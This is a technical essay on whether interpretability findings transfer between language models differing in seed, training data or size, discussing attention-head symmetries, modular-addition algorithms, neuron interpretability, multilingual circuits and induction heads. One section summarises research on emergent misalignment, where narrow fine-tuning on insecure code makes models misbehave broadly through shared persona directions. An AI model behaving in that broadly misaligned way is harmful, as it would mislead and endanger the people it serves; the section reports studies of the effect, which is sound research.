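Attention heads have more freedom. A head decides how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ by comparing a query $W_Qx_i$ with a key $W_Kx_j$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

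$$(A^{-T}W_Qx_i)^{T}(AW_Kx_j) = (W_Qx_i)^{T}(W_Kx_j),$$

so the numbers inside queries and keys can change completely while the attention pattern stays the same. The same trick works for the values that a head copies and the matrix that writes them out. (Rotary position encoding, common in current models, restricts the choice of $A$ for queries and keys but not for values.) A researcher can therefore compare two heads' attention patterns or their effects, but not the individual numbers inside them.

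Every component reads from the residual stream and writes to it through weight matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting those matrices to match leaves the output unchanged. The rotation has to be the same at every layer, because the stream is a running total. Stretching some directions more than others would change the output, because normalisation steps divide the stream by its size before a component reads it.

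| Part of the network | Reordering | Rescaling | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer | neurons, separately in each layer | each neuron, by a positive factor | no |
| Attention | whole heads within a layer | inside queries, keys and values | inside queries, keys and values |
| Residual stream | yes | by one common factor | one rotation for the whole network |

Training doesn't necessarily treat all these versions alike. Common optimisers adjust the step size for each weight separately, so they can favour some axes of the residual stream over others, even though the function doesn't depend on the choice of axes. But training doesn't favour any particular order of the heads in a layer. Their starting weights are drawn from the same distribution and they are all trained the same way, so each head is equally likely to end up with a given role.

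Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in Pythia-14M track noun phrases. That model has six layers of four heads, so it has $24^6$, or about 191 million, equivalent orderings, counting only the heads. Suppose that in every seed one head in layer 4 has the role, and that ablating it lowers accuracy by 60 points while ablating any of the other three has no effect. Ablating the same numbered head in a new seed would then lower accuracy by 15 points on average, but the actual drop would be 60 points a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise.

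Separately trained networks don't compute exactly the same function, so symmetries can't remove every selection node. Symmetries do provide a list of alignment maps to try. A selection node is the obvious candidate to explain any difference that remains under the best of these maps.

### Previous-token heads agree on timing more than position

If the head's number can't carry over, a claim about it needs some other content. Trott's paper, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which circuits in two models may correspond:

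- function, meaning that the components do the same job;
- development, meaning that they appear at a similar point in training;
- position, either the same layer or the same relative depth;
- relations, such as a head that always takes its input from another kind of head;
- configuration, meaning that they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

A component's function and relations are the most useful for a selection diagram because they can define an alignment map. Position narrows the search for the component, and development shows whether the target contains it yet.

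Trott tested two of these axes on previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it. The test covered nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints. For each head, Trott averaged the attention from each token in a sentence to its predecessor,

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. The text came from ten English stories.

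The strongest such head appeared at around step 1,000 in all four sizes. A single curve that used only the training step explained 95% of the variance across all 36 networks. The trajectories of two networks of the same size with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for networks of different sizes. Larger networks started earlier, improved faster and reached a higher peak.

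The heads' positions were much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

Part of this contrast comes from how Trott measured timing. The timing analysis takes the maximum of $R_h$ over all heads, so the order of the heads doesn't affect the result. It tracks a role, like the variable $r = h_1 + h_2$ in the checkpoint examples, whereas position is a property of the head that fills the role. The high $R^2$ is also easier to reach than it looks, because all 36 networks go from weak to strong previous-token attention, and one curve fits well as long as they do so at roughly the same time. The fitted onset varies between steps 512 and 2,000, so anyone using a checkpoint from that window still has to check whether the head has formed.

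The study also measures only where heads attend, and Trott acknowledges that establishing what they do would take a causal intervention. In Xu's experiments, one head lost its induction pattern and still contributed to the task, so a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its effect. These results make it likely that another seed of Pythia has a previous-token head by step 2,000, but they don't show how much accuracy that model would lose without one.

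### Clock and pizza

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a more detailed comparison, because researchers can write down the algorithm a network uses. The standard task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock the fixed number is 12, so 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 in place of 12, and argued that the transformers learned at least two different algorithms.

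Both algorithms place each number $a$ on a circle at angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ and the whole number $k$ is called the frequency. They differ in how they combine the two points:

- The clock adds the angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. Its score for a candidate answer $c$ is $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.
- The pizza averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. Its score is $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

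The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, $3 + 5$ and $1 + 7$ both make 8. The clock algorithm gives the answer 8 a score of 1 for both sums. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.87 for $3 + 5$, but the average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, so every answer to $1 + 7$ scores 0. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

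Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to be uniform. On single circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the uniform-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. When they kept only one of that network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of $a-b$. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the network with ordinary attention.

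The strength of attention and the width of the network largely determined which algorithm appeared, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. Still, if the variable is the combined point, one network computes it as a product and the other as an average. The selection diagram therefore needs a node on that variable and another on the step that turns the point into scores.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both networks in a way that removes these nodes. Their model is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, each leaves a set of candidates, and 10 is the only number in both sets.

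Since 59 is prime, it can't be split up like this. But a neuron with frequency $k$ responds most strongly to a band of answers that are close together on its circle. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other bands, and only the correct answer is in all of them. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. They also tested networks with one to four layers across many seeds, widths and training settings. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves mostly left accuracy intact, though later transformer layers needed more complicated waves than the first.

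In this description, the variables are the sets of candidates, and the answer is the number the sets have in common. Clock and pizza then have the same mechanisms, so the diagram has no selection nodes.

The choice of frequencies is closer to a pure seed effect, because it varies between training runs. McCracken and colleagues compare neurons with different frequencies by renumbering the inputs, which is also an alignment map. A neuron with frequency 17 looks like one with frequency 1 if we count the inputs in sevens, because $17 \times 7 = 119 = 2 \times 59 + 1$. For frequency 3 we count in twenties, because $3 \times 20 = 59 + 1$.

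The coarser description has fewer selection nodes, but it also covers fewer experiments. If a researcher keeps only the frequency-17 circle of a pizza network, the network fails on pairs that differ by about 26, because $17 \times 26$ leaves a remainder of 29, nearly half of 59. With only frequency 3, it fails on pairs that differ by about 10. We can't predict which sums go wrong from a diagram that omits the frequencies. Patching in the combined point from a run on $1+7$ makes a 12-hour clock network answer 8, but a one-circle pizza network then favors no answer, so the diagram for that experiment needs the selection node again.

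Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two networks do not differ even at the lower level. They took trained networks released by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined each group's inputs. In both kinds of network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance and the points filled a disc, as expected for the pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

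That would remove the selection node from the combining step, but not necessarily from the whole diagram. Zhong and colleagues had also measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. The similarity, where 1 is perfect symmetry, was 0.99 for their pizza example and 0.33 for their clock example. A shared disc in the first layer doesn't explain this gap, so some mechanism presumably still differs, either later in the network or in the small part of the variance outside the disc.

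### Features that the measuring tool fails to find twice

Networks trained on modular addition have the same kind of neuron whatever the seed, though its frequency and phase differ. Neurons in language models are less consistent across seeds. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared neuron activations in GPT-2 models trained from five seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models.

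One possible reason is that neurons are the wrong variables. Two networks trained from different seeds might represent the same concepts in different combinations of neurons, in which case the features in a learned dictionary should match better than the neurons do. But a dictionary's features also depend on its random seed, and the two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed shared just 30% of their features.

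Suppose someone trains one dictionary on each of two networks and finds that 30% of the features match. If dictionaries for these networks are as unstable as those for Llama 3 8B, two identical networks would give the same figure. The result is therefore not evidence that the networks differ, and it doesn't justify a selection node for each of the other 70%. Testing for a difference requires training several dictionaries on each network and comparing the overlap between networks with the overlap within each. If the overlap were 30% within networks and 20% between them, the networks' seeds would account for 10 percentage points of the mismatch.

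### The 2026 case for neurons

Several groups argued in 2026 that researchers had given up on neurons too early. The standard reason for using dictionaries is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many ways of packing them would be almost equally good, so there would be no reason to expect two seeds to produce the same one.

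Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in MLP layers were as sparse a set of features as a dictionary provides. In October, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition was a misreading of the early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. (Since the sign in a gated layer is arbitrary, a positive pole in one seed may correspond to a negative pole in another.)

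On this account, much of what looks like arbitrary packing comes from neurons expanding to detect related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata also reports that smaller image networks have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones have separate neurons for specific cars.

Two other studies tested neurons by intervening on them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. Simulating the neurons' strong activations from short descriptions of what they do undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating them. But they also found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

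*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model activates on prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels and on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases.

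Outputs are useful for comparing seeds because both networks use the same vocabulary. A neuron that promotes "John" is recognisable in either network, even if their residual streams are rotated relative to each other. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which is consistent with a single rotation applying to the whole stream. Two neurons matched by output may still respond to different inputs. If the first network's "John" neuron responds to password software and the second's does not, the diagram needs a selection node on that neuron.

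Researchers dispute how much the 90% figure shows. Cammarata says that it depends on how one counts weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still have more than one meaning. Cammarata's 2023 project found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure isn't directly comparable with the 90%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the new estimate for a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL itself is about 70%.

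If the case for neurons holds, matching two seeds becomes much simpler. An MLP layer allows reordering and at most some rescaling, but no rotation, so the alignment map for its neurons is mostly a matter of pairing them up. One way to do this is to run both networks on the same text and correlate every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. Suppose the correlations are:

| | Second network, neuron 1 | Second network, neuron 2 |
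|---|---|---|
| First network, neuron 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| First network, neuron 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Swapping the two neurons when matching the networks gives a total absolute correlation of 1.7, compared with 0.3 when matching by index. Positive rescaling doesn't change the correlation, and taking the absolute value removes the effect of flipped signs.

However, a neuron can have one clear function without having a counterpart in another seed, and the low figure for GPT-2 suggests that this is common, at least in older models. Cammarata gives two reasons to expect it. A neuron's offshoots may depend on where it started, and one seed may have a single car neuron where another divides the same function between two. In the second case, no reordering of the neurons makes the networks match, but the sum of the two neurons may match the one, so the alignment map has to pair groups of neurons instead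 of individual neurons. Ablating the single neuron then corresponds to ablating both of the others, and an experiment on only one of those two has no equivalent in the network with the single neuron.

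## Two networks trained on different data

Two models from different developers almost always differ in training data as well as seed. In interpretability research, a "difference in data" can mean a difference in either the prompts used in an experiment or the text used to train the networks.

If only the prompts differ, the source and target are the same network, so the selection node points at the prompt and reweighting by prompt type may be enough. If the training sets differ, the data are a training factor and may alter any mechanism. Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and mentions prompts only in a footnote as a possible further source of variation.

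Suppose that ablating a model's induction heads lowers its accuracy by 50 points on prompts with repeated phrases and by 5 points on all other prompts. In the original experiment, 20% of prompts have repeated phrases. In a new set, 60% do. For the same network, reweighting gives

$$\text{original: } 0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 5 = 14, \qquad \text{new: } 0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 5 = 32.$$

Suppose a second network, trained on more repetitive text, has spare heads that can copy when the main ones fail. The same ablation lowers its score by only 20 points on prompts with repeated phrases. Its average drop on the new prompts is $0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 5 = 14$, less than half of the predicted 32. The diagram needs two selection nodes, one on the prompt and one on the spare heads. The 14-point drop also happens to equal the drop in the original experiment, so someone who compared only the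 averages would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

### Models of English and Chinese

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of difference. Their first task was indirect object identification, the John-and-Mary task from the checkpoint studies. It has nearly the same structure in English and Chinese.

They began with one multilingual model, BLOOM-560M, which ranked the right name above the wrong one on 100% of English prompts and 95% of Chinese ones. For 50 prompts in each language, they recorded how often each attention head made a large contribution to the residual stream. The correlation between the two languages was 0.72, compared with 0.48 in a control that paired the English prompts with English prompts for an unrelated task. Using path patching, they then found nearly the same heads performing the same functions in both languages. This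 is good evidence that BLOOM uses one circuit for both, but it doesn't show the effect of different training data, because the weights were the same throughout.

Zhang and colleagues compared two separately trained networks, the English model GPT-2 small and the Chinese model CPM-distilled, which have the same architecture and number of parameters. The heads were in different places in the two networks, so Zhang and colleagues matched them by role. Both networks had heads that detect the repeated name, heads that stop later heads from attending to it, and name movers, which promote the correct name. They checked these roles with attention patterns on random tokens and with ablations. For example, when they ablated one of the inhibiting heads, the name movers began to promote both names instead of just the correct one.

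One part of the circuit differed. GPT-2 has "negative name movers", which write against the names and take their input from the inhibiting heads. CPM instead has a copy-suppression head, which takes its input directly from the heads that detect repetition. The two graphs therefore differ by an arrow at the level of roles, and an analyst would have to combine them before placing any selection nodes.

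It's doubtful that language explains this difference. Copy-suppression heads also appear in Pythia models, which trained mostly on English. The pair also differs in more than its data, since distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one, and the seeds presumably differ too. (Comparisons of Llama and Qwen, which have turned up politically loaded features, have a similar problem because those models also differ in architecture.)

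The shared roles are also weaker evidence for transport than they seem, because they mostly support a shared graph and don't show that the functions are the same. GPT-2 gave the right name as its top answer 97.5% of the time and CPM only 57.5%, so some functions must differ, at least in strength. An analyst could reasonably draw one graph for both networks and still put a selection node on every role.

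### Components that only English needs

The second task depends on grammar that only one of the languages has. English verbs change form in the past tense and Chinese verbs don't. Zhang and colleagues gave another multilingual model, Qwen2-0.5B, prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also…" in both languages, using 62 verbs. They found three groups of components:

- Copy heads in layer 21 promote the verb in both languages. Ablating them pushed the correct verb down by an average of 142 places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens in English, and by 202 in Chinese.
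- Two past-tense heads in layer 19 matter mainly in English. Ablating them moved present-tense verbs up by 83 places on average, while the correct past-tense verbs hardly moved. In Chinese, the correct verb moved up by fewer than 5 places.
- MLPs in the last few layers help to produce the English past-tense form. Ablating them cut the share of prompts with the right top answer from 58% to 18% in English, and only from about 25% to 24% in Chinese.

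The last comparison is the clearest, although the rate of correct top answers started low in Chinese and had less room to fall. The mechanism is the same in English and Chinese, because Qwen has one set of weights and its late MLPs compute the same function whatever the language. That function has little effect on Chinese prompts. The diagram has a single selection node, on the prompt, and reweighting the effects by language works. If half of the prompts are in each language, ablating the late MLPs should lower the rate of correct top answers by about 21 points.

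A researcher who tested only English prompts would have no Chinese figure to include in that sum. None of this shows whether a model trained only on Chinese would lack the past-tense components. Finding out would require separately trained networks, which Zhang and colleagues used only for the first task.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, came closer to varying the data alone. They trained 12-layer models with one architecture and one tokeniser on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. To find features they used transcoders, dictionaries that learn to reproduce what the MLPs compute. They then scored each feature by how evenly it was active across languages,

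$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f)\log p_l(f),$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language $l$. After normalisation, a feature that is active in only one language scores 0 and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

In every mixture the scores were low in the first layers, high in the middle and low again near the output. A model trained without English had the same pattern. Details depended on the mixture, and the overlap between features for other languages and those for English rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English grew.

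So the broad layout stays much the same even when the data changes a lot. But two models can have the same average scores at every layer and contain quite different features, so this similarity doesn't remove any particular selection node. Harrasse and colleagues also didn't measure how much the results vary with the seed. Their fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence about individual features. When they trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German alone, the largest changes were in the late layers, where most language-specific features are.

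### The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis

A general hypothesis would explain why a change of data might affect only a few mechanisms. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2021) calls it the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually alter only some of the causal mechanisms behind it.

Their example concerns weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different proportions of high stations, but altitude lowers temperature through the same physics in both. Suppose that 90% of high stations and 10% of low ones have a cold year in either country. If half of the stations are high in one country and only 10% are in the other, the countries differ only in the mechanism that determines altitude.

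The sparsity disappears if we describe the same data in the wrong causal direction. The share of cold stations that are high is $0.45/(0.45+0.05) = 0.9$ in the first country and $0.09/(0.09+0.09) = 0.5$ in the second. The overall share of cold stations changes too, so both factors differ. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry et al., 2022) uses this contrast to choose between causal graphs by counting how many conditional distributions change between environments under each graph. One could compare alignment maps for two networks in the same way, by counting the selection nodes that each map requires.

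Schölkopf and colleagues proposed the hypothesis for processes in the world and derived it from a principle of independent mechanisms. According to this principle, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. For example, the choice of where to put weather stations has no effect on atmospheric physics.

A trained network satisfies only part of this. While the network runs, its mechanisms are separate, so an experimenter can replace one without changing the rest. During training they are closely linked, because all the weights adjust to reduce the same error. In the two-unit network, where $h_1 = w_1x_1$ and $h_1$ enters the output with weight $v_1$, the output is right only if $w_1v_1 = 2$, so anyone who knows that $w_1$ is 1 can infer that $v_1$ is 2. Changing one weight also alters the later updates to the others, as the masked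 training example showed.

For the hypothesis to hold for a network's weights, the network would have to use separate components for separate regularities in its data. Then a change in one regularity, such as how often phrases repeat, would be relevant to only a few components. Training would also have to limit the resulting updates mostly to those components, even though all the network's components are trained on the same error.

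*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) points out that a model built from causal mechanisms needs only partial adaptation after a shift, whereas one with a non-causal structure needs fine-tuning throughout. Supervised fine-tuning of language models changes most weights, which looks like a sign of non-causal structure, but this is weak evidence because gradient descent changes weights slightly even when the changes don't matter.

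An approximate version of the hypothesis is easier to test. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, relate small changes in training data to changes inside the network by

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh.$$

Here $h$ lists the weights given to different kinds of training data, and $\mu$ has one number per component, measuring how much the loss rises as that component's parameters vary around their trained values. $\chi_{ik}$ is the response of component $i$ to slightly more data of kind $k$. *Structural Inference* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) calls these responses susceptibilities. If adding repeated text changed the values for three components by 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02, the shift would be sparse, but changes of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.35 would not be.

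In a language model with 3 million parameters, one of the main patterns in this matrix linked repeated text to the induction circuit. The circuit formed sooner when Wang and Murfet gave the relevant tokens more weight, and later or not at all when they gave them less.

### Training without a reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a larger experiment of this kind. They trained two models, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same text with the same seed and settings. For one model, they left out the error on every token it could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7% of all tokens. These tokens still appeared in the text, but the model was not directly trained to predict them.

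The ordinary model developed 12 heads, out of 128, that matched earlier text with a score above 80%. The model trained with copyable tokens masked developed only one, and its accuracy at continuing random repeated sequences was 66% lower at the end of training. To check whether training on fewer tokens alone explained the difference, Şahin and colleagues masked the same number of tokens at random in a third model. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on repeated sequences was 93.7% in the ordinary model, 93.5% with random masking and 13.3% with copyable tokens masked.

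Training without copying left much else intact. On 34 tasks where the model must infer a rule from examples, such as matching countries to capitals, average accuracy was 20.6% in the ordinary model and 19.5% in the one trained without copying. When no example had the same answer as the question, so that copying couldn't help, the second model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. The heads that carry information about the task still formed in the second model, and ablations showed that they still mattered.

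This is some of the best evidence that a specific change in data can have a fairly specific effect inside a network. But the change in data also had other effects. Of the ten heads that best matched earlier text, six lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. Scores on individual tasks also changed a lot. Naming a musician's instrument fell from 23.9% to 1.4%, while putting verbs into the past tense rose from 55.3% to 78.2%. Şahin and colleagues looked closely at only a few kinds of head, so other parts of the network may have changed undetected.

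The shared seed may make such pairs easier to align. When the researchers patched information about previous tokens into the untrained network, a few heads showed a slight tendency to match earlier text. These included two of the top three matching heads in the model trained without copying. Pairing heads by position may therefore work somewhat better here than for two networks with different seeds, though three heads are very little evidence.

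### Differences that disappear with more training

Some changes to training data affect only when a mechanism forms. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* retrained small Pythia models with the original seeds and data order, but removed or repeated up to 10% of the training samples during the period when induction heads form. These samples had the largest estimated influence on the heads, and many were repetitive text such as LaTeX or XML. Removing them delayed the heads and repeating them made the heads form earlier, while doing the same to random samples had almost no effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the influential samples were removed or repeated.

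A selection node can thus be necessary at one checkpoint and nearly unnecessary at a later one, even though the training sets still differ. These samples also influenced other induction heads about ten times as much as heads of other kinds, which supports the idea that the effect is local. But the estimate covers only direct effects on a head's own weights and leaves out those that pass through changes in earlier components, so it probably makes the change look more local than it is.

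The timing of the data matters as well as its content. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes models with the same initial parameters and data order that differed only in when training gave extra weight to text suited to induction. Extra weight at the right time made induction heads form at about step 5,000 instead of 7,000. Extra weight too early delayed the heads or stopped them from forming stably. A description of the two training sets that left out timing would miss this difference.

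### When the effect lands somewhere else

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads by adding data. They interspersed ordinary training text with snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, in the original order, in reverse, or in a mixture of both. They trained every model of a given size for the same number of steps. They then ablated the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the percentage change in average accuracy on 19 simple tasks.

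| Parameters | Ordinary text | Forward copies added | Reversed copies added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | −4.9% | −5.3% | −19.2% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −10.3% | −8.3% | −12.5% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −14.5% | −12.9% | −8.7% |

The models trained on ordinary text depended most on these heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets led several heads to learn copying, so that others could take over when the strongest were ablated. As in the example at the start of the section, the node belongs on the spare heads, and the source's ablation result overestimates the damage. The figures for the smallest models are noisy, since ablating random heads in the one trained on ordinary text raised its accuracy by 17%.

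Reversed snippets also failed to produce heads that copy in reverse, and scores for this behaviour stayed close to zero at every size. Knowing what the training data rewards is therefore not enough to predict which mechanism will change, or even whether the intended one will exist.

Reweighting the data can also replace the whole algorithm a network learns. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to classify sequences of brackets using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks that every bracket closes in the right order, and the other checks only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The sequence ")(" satisfies only the second rule. Changing the weight of certain training examples changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule.

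Their theory explains how a small change could do this. Each solution has a learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which is lower when more of the nearby weight settings work almost as well. If two solutions fit $n$ examples equally well, the leading term in the log of the odds of the first over the second is

$$(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\log n.$$

With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the first solution is favoured by 100 to 1. If reweighting the data changes the difference to −0.5, the odds become 1 to 100. These odds apply to Bayesian learning. Wang and Murfet hypothesise that the account extends to gradient descent, and their experiments support this. If they're right, applying sparse mechanism shift to weights requires a further condition that the change in data doesn't switch training from one solution to another. The two bracket rules don't need the same variables, since only the first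 needs one for whether a closing bracket ever comes too early.

### Narrow data and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is the most widely studied case of narrow data with broad effects. Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one domain, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated domains. Most of this broad misbehaviour disappears if the training data presents the same code as material for a security course. Two fine-tuned models can thus behave very differently on ordinary questions because their training data framed identical code differently.

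A small change in mechanism can cause a broad change in behaviour if it alters how the network computes an internal variable that affects the answers to most prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports something close to this in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Harmful data from four unrelated domains acted through the same small set of directions, which existed before fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the activations during fine-tuning prevented the broad misbehaviour, and adding them to the original model produced it. Other researchers have found similar directions in independently fine-tuned models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes a way to trace them to individual heads by patching from the fine-tuned model into the base model.

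The effects of fine-tuning are also partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar directions on training and test prompts, which is consistent with a shared internal mechanism.

Drawing a single selection node on that route would still be premature. Removing the same directions from the weight updates, instead of from the activations, did not prevent the misbehaviour, and editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove it. The effect of the data seems to pass through a few directions, but the weight changes that produce it may be spread over many components, each of which would need its own node.

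## A small network and a larger one

In nearly all the pairs so far, every component had at least a nominal partner in the other network, the component with the same layer and number. When one network is larger, some of its components have no partner. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 16, so at least 240 of Medium's 384 heads have no partner in Small.

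Mechanistic Validity is an online collection of criteria and scripts for testing interpretability claims. Its page *A12 — Transportability (Pearl & Bareinboim)* proposes a selection diagram for this pair, with GPT-2 Small as the source and GPT-2 Medium as the target. Selection nodes mark components whose mechanisms differ, for example because of "different head counts" or different learned representations. A circuit transfers if its causal structure doesn't depend on anything that a selection node affects.

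The script for this analysis is an unwritten stub. The page also defines a simpler invariance score for two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$,

$$\text{Invariance} = 1 - \frac{\text{SHD}(C_1, C_2)}{|C_1| + |C_2|},$$

where SHD, the structural Hamming distance, is the number of edges one has to change to turn one circuit into the other. A score above 0.8 means that the circuit is transportable, and a score below 0.4 means that it is specific to one model.

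### Head counts and shared edges

A selection node has to point at a variable, and a head count isn't a variable because no function inside the network computes it and no experiment can set it while the network runs. The head count determines which variables the graph contains, so it belongs under architecture in the larger graph of training factors.

The invariance score measures how far two graphs agree. A selection diagram instead takes the graph as shared and marks where the functions differ, which the score does not measure. The reweighted two-unit network has the same edges as its source and scores 1, although the same experiment can give different results in the two networks.

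The score also penalises differences in size. If the small network's circuit has 20 edges and the large network's circuit has the same 20 and 40 more, the score is $1 - 40/80 = 0.5$, although the large network contains the whole of the small circuit. Real circuits can differ in size by nearly this much. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for the circuits that five Pythia models use to continue a repeated sequence of words. When they set the cut-off for each model, the circuit had about 1,400 edges in the 160-million-parameter model and about 3,500 in the 410-million-parameter one. Even if the larger circuit contained the smaller, their invariance score could not exceed 0.58.

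A low score is weak evidence of different mechanisms even within a single network. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control, and searched for circuits three times in each condition. The 75 circuits differed in their edges, and circuits for rarer words were larger. But edges found in only one band also helped in the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. As a check, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and their method detected the difference.

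Before comparing circuits in networks of different sizes, it makes sense to search each network several times and keep only the edges that most searches find, as Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest. This doesn't settle which heads in the two networks to pair.

### The indirect-object task in two sizes of GPT-2

The best-studied example is indirect object identification, the John-and-Mary task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small does it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model scores the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56 logits (the raw scores from which it computes probabilities). Their circuit of 26 heads works in the same three main steps as Pythia's: some heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads stop later heads from attending to it, and name movers copy the other name.

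The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when the output of every head outside it was replaced with that head's average output. The name movers were also tested directly, by passing a name through a head's weights and checking whether it came out among the head's top five tokens. It did for more than 95% of samples with the three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis in GPT-2 Medium and found heads for all of these steps.

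| Role | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | duplicate-token and induction heads | duplicate-token and induction heads |
| Inhibit attention to it | 4 heads, layers 7–8 | 3 heads, layers 12–13 |
| Copy the other name | 3 heads, layers 9–10 | at least 6 heads, layers 14–19 |
| Push a name down | 2 heads, mainly against the right name | 1 head, against the repeated name |

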